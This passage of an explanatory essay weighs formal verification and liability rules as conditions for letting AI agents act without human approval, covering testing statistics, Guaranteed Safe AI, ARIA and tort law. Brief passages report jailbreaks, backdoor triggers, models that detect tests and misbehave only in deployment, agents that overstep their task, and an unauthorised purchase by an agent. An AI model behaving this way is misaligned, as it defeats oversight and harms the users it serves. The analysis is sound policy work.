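# Formal verification and liability rules as conditions for letting AI agents act without human approval

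## What final action, formal verification and liability mean

An AI agent is a system in which a learned model chooses and carries out actions, such as payments, messages or commands to a computer, in pursuit of a goal. The model is usually a large neural network, with billions of parameters or more, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions on the AI company Anthropic's public programming interface, while customer service, sales and finance account for much smaller shares.

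Early agents of this kind asked a person before most steps, but this is becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests in its programming agent, Claude Code, with an automated check by default. People often name two conditions for letting an agent act alone: a verifiable guarantee about what it will do, and a clear rule on who pays if it does harm.

### Final actions

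A final action is a step that takes effect in the world without a human approving it first. An agent that ranks three flights has made a recommendation, since someone still has to book one. If the agent proposes a booking and makes it only after the traveller agrees, the booking is an approved action. If the agent books immediately and the traveller has a day to cancel, the booking is provisional, and it becomes final if the day passes without anyone reviewing it.

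Most agents mix all of these. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver signs off on consequential steps and supplies things like passwords, and whatever the agent does in between is final. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. Even a very capable agent can ask before every step, so letting it take final actions is a choice.

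Three cases put pressure on the definition.

An approver who clicks yes to everything has still, on paper, approved every action. Ordinary use comes close to this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless, and users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A controlled study provides stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. People guarding their own work may do better, since the testers had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing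 for a product that removes the prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

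British data protection law has a test for whether human approval counts. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, weigh the relevant facts, have authority to change the outcome, and step in while a change is still possible. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment. If software marks candidates red, amber or green and a hiring manager rejects the reds after only a glance, the ICO holds that the software legally made the decision. By the same standard, approvals clicked through without review do not count, and the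 agent's actions are final. These approvals do still put the approver's name on the record, which matters below.

The second case is an agent that is free to spend up to a cap set by a person. Under the ICO's guidance, a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the machine only applies it. Similarly, an agent that refuses a purchase above the cap is applying a person's decision. But the agent chooses what to buy below the cap, so each purchase is a final action within a boundary that a human approved. Approving the instruction amounts to approving the purchase only when the instruction leaves nothing to choose, as with an instruction to buy a particular seat on a particular train if it costs less than £80.

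The boundary limits the loss but does little to improve the agent's choices. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it, since harm can come from a sequence of steps that each look innocent. Boundaries are nonetheless popular because they reduce how often people are asked for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that approving everything inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, cut the number of prompts by 84%.

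The third case, a trade that the firm can cancel for an hour, is harder. If cancelling puts everyone back where they were and a trader reviews the trade within the hour, the review comes before any lasting effect and works much like approval. If nobody reviews the trade, it becomes final when the hour ends, and the failure to cancel it does not count as approval. But cancelling seldom restores everything. Within the hour, the other side may have made further trades to cover its position, and other agents may have reacted to the price. Those effects are final immediately. The ICO is stricter and wants a human involved before an organisation applies a decision to anyone.

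Being able to undo an action is still useful, and designers sort actions partly by how reversible they are. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person, depending on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical example, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, with a limited view of each customer's system. The same research found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A cancellation period allows people who work this way to supervise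 an agent, but only delays the agent's actions if nobody is watching.

### Proof, testing, audit and safety case

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that a system meets a stated property for every input the property covers. This property, called the specification, defines exactly what the system must or must not do. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the method as writing both the system and the requirement as mathematics, then using an algorithm to determine whether the system meets the requirement.

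As a toy example, a short program could enforce the spending cap by keeping a running total of payments, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a payment, the program checks whether it would push the total over the cap. If not, the program pays and updates the total; otherwise it refuses and leaves the total unchanged. The specification is that the total never exceeds the cap.

The proof starts with a total of zero, which is within the cap. If the total is within the cap before a request, it is still within the cap afterwards, because the program either refuses, which leaves the total unchanged, or pays, which it does only when the new total is also within the cap. So the total stays within the cap however many requests come and whatever the agent is trying to do. The proof doesn't depend on any knowledge of the model inside the agent. A runtime check is a program like this one, which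 sits outside the model, inspects each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule.

The proof covers only a number in a computer's memory. To conclude that the bank account will lose no more than the cap, one must also assume that every payment passes through the program, that the bank charges the amount requested, and that no second copy of the program is running and keeping its own total. Such assumptions belong to the world model, the mathematical description of the agent's surroundings that a proof about real effects relies on. If one of them is false, the account can lose more than the cap even though the proof is valid.

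Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at the results. Bollig's notes contain a pair of tiny neural networks that show how far this can differ from proof. Both take two numbers and have the same layout. The first computes

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂,

which equals x₁ when x₁ is the larger and x₂ otherwise. That short argument proves, for all pairs of numbers, that the network returns the larger one. The second network has untidier weights, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Given 3 and 2 it returns 3.049; given 4 and 9, 9.026; given 4 and 93, 92.79. A tester with those three results would reasonably report that it finds the larger number with a small error. But put −5 and −5 through the same weights and the answer is 0.07. None of the three tests involved a negative number, whereas a proof for all pairs would have had to deal with them. A fourth test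 could have exposed this flaw, but an agent meets such varied situations that no affordable number of tests comes near to covering them.

In an audit, an outsider compares an organisation's records, procedures and samples of past behaviour with a standard. An audit can show that a company did what it promised, but not how its agent will behave in the future. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feng and colleagues list its parts as the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Proofs, test results and audits can all serve as evidence, but the conclusion is still a judgement because somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough.

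### Who pays, and under which rule

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually a duty to compensate the victim. When an agent does damage, four parties matter: the developer, who builds the model or the agent; the deployer, who puts the agent to work; the user, who asks it to do something; and the injured third party, who may have had no dealings with the others. For example, a travel company (the deployer) might run a booking agent on another firm's model (the developer), and the agent might cancel a stranger's hotel room (the third party) while serving a customer (the user). One company can fill two of these roles, and "developer" often covers several firms. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, uses "developer" for everyone who builds the base model or the software around it, because victims can rarely tell which contributor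 had control.

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. In Interface's example, a café owner leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking and must compensate a customer who falls in, because anyone could have foreseen the fall and shut the hatch.

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Under this rule, a chemical plant that followed every safety standard must still compensate villagers injured in an accident there.

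Product liability is the legal responsibility of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. If a portable charger catches fire in normal use, the manufacturer pays for the damage unless it can show that the charger had no defect when it left the factory.

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets listed requirements. A legislature could, for instance, protect any deployer whose agent had passed a prescribed form of verification, so meeting the verification condition would release the deployer from the liability condition.

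### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for the two conditions runs as follows.

1. Human approval of a consequential action does two jobs: it catches errors before they take effect, and it supplies someone answerable for the result.
2. A final action has no such approval behind it, so whoever lets an agent take final actions must replace both jobs.
3. Only formal verification replaces the catching of errors well enough, because tests sample the possible situations and a proof covers every one that its specification names.
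4. Only a clear liability rule replaces the answerable person, because an agent has no money to compensate victims and no reason to fear having to.
5. An agent should therefore take final actions only where a proof covers them and a liability rule settles who pays.

This is a reconstruction. Writers usually argue for proof and for liability separately, and few would accept all five lines, some of which are already in doubt.

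The first is incomplete. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers put a person into an automated decision, including correcting errors and supplying accountability. Others include taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, slowing things down, protecting a job, and respecting the dignity of whoever the decision affects. A formal proof or a liability payment does not give a prisoner the hearing that some people think a human being owes them. The argument therefore fits purchases and software changes better than parole.

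The third premise depends mostly on what counts as "well enough." Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began seizing their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. Review helped a great deal, but the error rate was still very high. If human review performs that badly, something well short of proof could replace it. In the study with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated check, a learned classifier with no proof behind it, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. A defender of the premise has to argue that final actions require a higher standard than human reviewers meet, perhaps because one agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times. Anthropic lends this some support by still recommending that people review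 an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The motive for the fourth premise comes from *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, where Artzt and deVadoss argue that rules on authority, negligence and consent presuppose that a person decided or approved, and that without that person it becomes unclear who is accountable. But holding a human answerable was often a poor arrangement already. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had any real power over the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same scapegoating, since set-ups with a human in them often fail for reasons outside that human's control. An approver who clicks yes to everything is in this position, answerable for actions they hardly check.

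Existing law may also already hold someone liable. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. If courts and regulators apply that principle generally, the liability condition would add little to existing law.

Even a sound argument would not settle whether the two conditions are usual. That depends on what people have required before letting a machine act without approval, and the evidence is found in fields where machines already do so.

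## Why testing is said to be too weak and proof is demanded

The case for replacing human approval with proof rests on the claim that no practical amount of testing can show that an agent's dangerous errors are rare enough. Much of the argument is arithmetic that engineers worked out for aircraft and cars well before anyone applied it to AI agents.

### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

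Suppose an agent fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no effect on the outcome of the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester who has seen n clean trials rules out every value of p that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

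(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes 300 clean trials to show that the rate is below about 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the tester would then need 4.7 million trials. Even one in a million may be too high, since an agent that takes a million actions a day would fail about once a day at that rate.

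Road deaths are rarer still. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The report repeats the calculation for harder questions and for commoner accidents, always at 95% confidence and with the same fleet:

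| Miles (and time) needed to show | No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | The true rate to within 20% | 20% better than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

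Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves when the report came out. That was nearly enough to answer the easiest question about crashes, but less than a two-hundredth of what the easiest question about deaths requires. Testing can therefore establish a lot about frequent, minor failures but almost nothing about rare, severe ones. Small improvements are also harder to demonstrate than large ones. Showing that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

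Flight software has to meet a stricter standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the example of a system that must have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. On average, testing a single copy would take over a million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Under the rule of three, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure.

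Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways to get by with fewer tests. One is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers have already fixed. In an earlier experiment, fixing six bugs had cut the chance that a program failed on a given input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. Another way is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority's output. If each version errs once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Developers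 who use one AI model to check another face the same problem, since two models with similar training may well share blind spots.

One exception is a system that makes only one decision a month. If testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, testing the system to the flight standard would take only 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers make ten or more decisions a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also holds that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

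AI agents are more like the exception than like a flight computer. An agent might make a large payment a few times a day, and its developer can run thousands of simulated copies at once, so three million trials need not take as long as they would on a road. The argument against testing agents therefore depends less on the number of trials than on whether the trials resemble real use.

### Why an agent's trials do not represent its use

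The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the situations the agent will meet after release, but test suites are seldom built that way. If a developer produces three million trials by changing names and amounts in 3,000 scenarios, and the agent behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the developer learns about as much as 3,000 trials would show. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore one in a thousand.

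Someone must also decide whether each trial was a failure, which is harder when an email misstates a contract than when a plane leaves its flight path. If the judge, human or machine, notices only half of the failures, n trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n.

Attackers are a bigger problem for testing. The wording that makes an agent hand over a password might appear in only one in a billion ordinary requests, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also describes an extreme case in which someone with access to training plants a hidden trigger that cryptography makes very hard to find without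 already knowing it.

Tasks also change, partly because of the agents. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they learn how cautious the cars are, and a safety record from before that change would no longer apply. A fraudster who discovers that a company's agent pays small invoices without question will send it fraudulent ones. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that such shifts will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

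Each update to the model also creates a new system, and strictly speaking its count of clean trials starts at zero. Developers can rerun a test suite, but they have to repeat that work for every version. A proof about the model's own behaviour would also have to be redone, while a proof about a runtime check outside the model would still hold because it doesn't depend on the model.

Finally, a model might detect when it is being tested and misbehave only in real use. It would then show no failures in testing, and more trials would not help unless testers could make them indistinguishable from real use. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this possibility as a main reason why experiments alone cannot rule out a model that sets out to subvert its evaluation.

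A proof covers every input in its specification, not just a sample. If the specification includes the input that an attacker would choose, the proof applies however rarely that input occurs and whether or not the model detects a test. But it is unclear whether anyone can state the right property and describe the world accurately enough for the proof to be useful.

### What Guaranteed Safe AI requires

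*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is the fullest statement of the demand for proof. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to bear the burden of showing, in quantitative terms, that the systems are safe. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports relying on theory over trial and error, but engineers achieved that improvement without a computer-checked proof for each bridge.

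The framework consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier. For an agent that pays a company's invoices, the specification might require that the chance of paying anyone who is not owed money stay below one in a million per year. The world model describes how genuine and forged invoices arrive, what the agent can see of them, and what the bank does with the agent's instructions. The verifier determines whether the agent would meet the specification in the world the model describes.

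An appendix gives the formal version. An agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has observed and done. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some things, such as what a particular person will do, and the guarantee should hold for every distribution in the set. The specification, ψ, gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier, V, calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. In the invoice example, ψ would be the probability of a wrongful payment, and the permitted range would be zero to one in a million.

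Under this definition, the guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate of that limit that becomes exact as the verifier gets more computing time. This is looser than the claim that only formal verification is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety case can draw on experiments, theory or both if it yields a quantitative guarantee, though they expect testing alone to be insufficient for the more dangerous systems.

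Each part has a demanding job, and the paper grades the possible approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

The world model must cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where it simplifies. The paper's scale for world models starts at level 0, which means no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, it has a proven link to the laws of physics. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. For an agent that deals with customers or markets, the paper acknowledges that a model written entirely by hand may never be accurate enough, so machines would have to learn at least part of it.

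The specification must express mathematically what people care about, and ideally the public would deliberate over how much risk it allows. Engineers routinely specify limited rules, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. A rule that an assistant must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify. The paper sketches one definition, on which an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. People will disagree about which default to choose. Measurable stand-ins for harm are risky because a capable system may find ways to satisfy the stand-in while still causing harm. Written instructions that another AI model interprets are at level 2 of 7 on this scale.

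The verifier's scale runs from no guarantee at level 0 to a proof short enough for a person to read at level 10. Standard test suites are at level 2 and automated attempts to break the system at levels 4 and 5. Only levels 8 to 10 provide what the authors call strong guarantees, and they all require a mathematical limit on either how much the verifier has left unexamined or the probability of failure. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI search for the proof and rely on a small, simple program to check it.

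The obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong. The paper responds that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, a proof covering a million steps guarantees only about a 37% probability that the property holds. Raising that to 95% requires an ε of about one in 20 million. If the only evidence for ε came from watching the model's predictions, then by the rule of three it would take roughly 60 million predictions without an error to establish that rate, which brings back the statistical problem that proof was meant to avoid.

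Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them. Engineers can also base their trust in a model on physics or the published rules of a payment network, not only on repeated observation. And a monitor can watch for signs that the model is failing and hand control to a simpler backup. These points make proof more useful than testing where people understand the agent's surroundings well, but a proof about an agent in an open market is still weaker than a proof about a computer's memory. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the tradition that certifies aircraft and nuclear systems, call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals "speculative" in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

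### How ARIA changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, backed the idea with £59 million. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. ARIA explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that existing techniques "can't be relied upon empirically to ensure safety". The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies an AI's output before letting it through. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need.

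ARIA cancelled the competition and never awarded that money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had expected to select none of the applicants. Commercial AI models had improved faster than he had predicted, and he thought many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway.

In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Ammann redirects the £18 million to tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce mathematical models and proofs. She judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely", and turns the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites teams to build critical security software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles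 while a separate team attacks the results. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter.

The early plan put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world, whereas the first projects under the new plan aim to prove things about software that AI helps to write. Part of the older ambition survives, since Ammann still hopes that guarantees will let AI work in "domains that today require human-in-the-loop oversight at every step". ARIA did not conclude that gatekeepers cannot work, and faster progress made it more hopeful that AI can write proofs. But ARIA had set out to build consensus and no longer expects it in time, which is evidence against the idea that proof is becoming a normal condition for letting AI act.

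### How well human approval catches errors

Nobody has proved that human approvers are reliable, so requiring proof holds agents to a standard that approvers have not met. When researchers and auditors have measured approvers' reliability, the results have often been poor, as they were for Anthropic's paid testers and Michigan's fraud reviewers.

If an agent proposes one dangerous command in every 10,000 actions, an approver as alert as those testers would reduce the number that go through from 10 to 8.6 per 100,000 actions. Anthropic's automated check, which caught 89% in the same study, would reduce it to 1.1. An approver would have to catch 99% to reduce it to one in a million. If society accepts the human approver, it is hard to see why the automated check should need a proof.

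Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine's output even against contrary evidence. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant followed a robot guide, although it had malfunctioned earlier and a clearly marked exit was available. Vigilance decrement is the loss of attention that comes with watching a system that nearly always works. Htin's example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. The fall in the testers' refusal rate over a long session fits the same pattern. Neither example involved approving an agent's proposals, so they are more useful for explaining the testers' result than for predicting the size of the effect elsewhere.

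Even an attentive reviewer cannot catch some errors. Hospitals may use a diagnostic system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors cannot see, so a doctor who has to approve its findings cannot check them by looking at the scans.

This weakens the demand for proof considerably, because comparing a check with human approvers can take little testing. If a check catches 25 of 100 planted commands, we can have high confidence that it does better than Anthropic's testers did on commands of that kind. The comparison takes much more testing where people are good at the job, as they are at avoiding fatal crashes. So testing is most likely to be enough for the approvals that people handle worst, which are long runs of routine prompts.

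Defenders of proof reply that human mistakes are scattered, since one tired reviewer has no effect on another, whereas thousands of copies of an agent may share a flaw that an attacker can trigger in all of them at once. A low average failure rate is not very reassuring if the failures happen at the same time. Defenders also object to judging human approval by its worst form. Htin describes a design for sentencing software in which judges write down their reasoning before they see the machine's risk score, and must reconcile the two if they differ. A reviewer working that way may catch far more errors than one who clicks through prompts, and a machine that replaces such a reviewer should have to match that. These arguments justify a higher standard where an error would be severe or would spread, but they do not show that only a proof can meet it.

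### Mixed evidence and release in stages

Aviation can use testing and proof together. Regulators certify airliners to a standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how they do this without a million years of tests. If all that is known about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failure is only about even. If engineers have also examined its design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. The evidence for that confidence can include formal proofs, hazard analysis, and records of how the engineers built the system. A safety case combines this evidence with the test results.

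Even in that tradition, proof is only one kind of evidence. Some of the worst accidents happen when every component works as specified but the components interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby list the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among them. A proof that each component meets its specification would not have revealed a hazard missing from the specification. Nobody can learn from experience how much weight proof deserves at the highest levels of reliability, because, as Butler and Finelli point out, experiments can compare formal verification with redundancy only in systems that fail often enough to observe.

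Supporters of proof can reply that this method depends on understanding the design, and that we lack this understanding for large learned models. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it is infeasible for machine learning at present, so the tenfold bonus is not available for the model itself. They propose placing little trust in the model and surrounding it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can examine and verify in the ordinary way. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture, with tests that need few resources for now, proofs where they are feasible, and several layers of protection. The two camps disagree mainly about how far guarantees can eventually extend.

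Releasing a system in stages reduces the amount of evidence needed at the start. An aircraft type may have to go a billion hours without a catastrophe over its whole life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to justify that year, and the experience gained helps justify the next. For agents, a developer could begin with few users and low spending limits and raise both as the record grows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar scheme in which a system could receive permission to run for a fixed period and shut down safely at the end unless it passes verification again.

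Waiting for better evidence can cause deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* models a future in which self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver. It estimates they would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. The figure assumes the cars keep improving until they are about 90% safer in 2035, so it supports early release only for a technology that gets better with use.

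Staged deployment works when early failures are small, visible and repairable. It also assumes that the future will resemble the past, an assumption that attackers, updates and changing tasks all undermine. An airline adds aircraft over years, but a company can multiply its agents overnight, and an attacker who knows of a flaw can wait to use it until the spending limits rise. Bloomfield and Rushby exclude systems whose failure would be irreversible or of high consequence to society, because even one such failure is too many to learn from. The demand for proof, or for a human approver who really does review the actions, is still largely justified for such systems, but much less so for a refundable purchase under a low spending cap.

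Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects that release in stages is unfair because it exposes early adopters to more risk than those who come later. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the risk is unequal but think staged release is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day. That answer is easier to accept for people who chose to take part than for a pedestrian, or for a stranger whose hotel booking an agent cancels. Kalra and Paddock, who also expect some uncertainty to remain after any amount of testing, recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability.

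## Why someone must be made to pay for an agent's harm

Suppose the travel company's agent cancels a stranger's hotel room, and she has to pay $400 for another room that night. If no rule makes anyone reimburse her, the company gains from letting the agent act alone while she bears the cost of the agent's mistake. Supporters of liability object on three grounds. The company has little reason to prevent the next cancellation (deterrence), the stranger is $400 poorer (compensation), and nobody has to explain what happened or put it right (answerability).

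Other arrangements can do one of these jobs without the others. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a scheme would get the stranger her $400, but it would give the company no reason to fix the agent unless the company's contributions rose with the harm the agent did. A fine paid to the state deters harm but doesn't compensate the victim. Ordinary liability is attractive because a single payment does some of each job. A party that could have prevented the harm pays the victim, often after a dispute in which that party has to account for what it did.

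### How liability makes a company careful

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that sank in New York Harbor had been careless. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. If a check costs $10,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%, it prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year, so a reasonable company would buy it.

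Both main liability rules give the company a reason to buy the check. Under negligence, a company without the check faces an expected $30,000 in damages, and spending $10,000 on the check frees it from liability. Under strict liability, the company pays for every loss, so buying the check reduces its total expected costs from $30,000 to $20,000. The economist Steven Shavell gives the general result that, under either rule, a company chooses the level of care that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, as long as it can pay and courts set the standard of care correctly.

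Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they discourage the activity itself. Suppose each booking by an agent costs its deployer 2 cents in checks and still causes an expected 5 cents of harm to strangers. A booking that earns 4 cents is not worth making, because its full cost is 7 cents. Under negligence, a deployer that runs the checks pays only the 2 cents, so it makes the booking. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm too, so it doesn't. As Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*, courts generally judge how carefully someone acted and not how often, partly because the right amount of an activity is hard to determine. This matters a great deal for agents because a company can start another thousand copies at little cost.

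### Proving fault when nobody chose the act

Courts also need more information to apply negligence than to apply strict liability. Under strict liability, they have to establish the harm and who caused it. To find negligence, they must also work out what care would have been reasonable and how much the defendant took. If a court cannot observe a precaution, it cannot include that precaution in the standard of care, and the company has no legal reason to take it.

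Much of the care that goes into an agent is of this kind, such as how thoroughly the developer filtered the training data. The harmful act came from a model, so the victim has to trace it to a human choice in the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or the user's request. Often nobody can tell which of these caused the act. People cannot work out the reasons for a decision from billions of learned weights, and the model may act differently if someone repeats the request.

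In February 2025, for example, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, even though OpenAI had built safeguards against such purchases. Haykel takes this as a sign that agents may cause harm even when their designers were not grossly negligent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence also misses the most important decision, which is whether to release a model at all. If an SUV driver runs someone over, a court asks whether she was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model. A developer could then escape liability by following established practices that everyone knows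 are inadequate. Weil would have courts apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, replies that AI is less unusual than this suggests. Courts already decide medical malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have helped, and they could apply the same solutions to agents. Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable without proof of carelessness. But Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, expect manufacturing defects to be irrelevant to agents that are pure software. Victims would then have to argue that the design was unreasonable, which is close to proving negligence. So the difficulty of proving fault depends partly on how courts classify bad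 training data.

Technical research may also help identify which harms a developer should foresee and which precautions are reasonable, as Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose in *Position: AI Agents & Liability*. It would help most with kinds of failure that researchers have already studied.

### A company too small to pay

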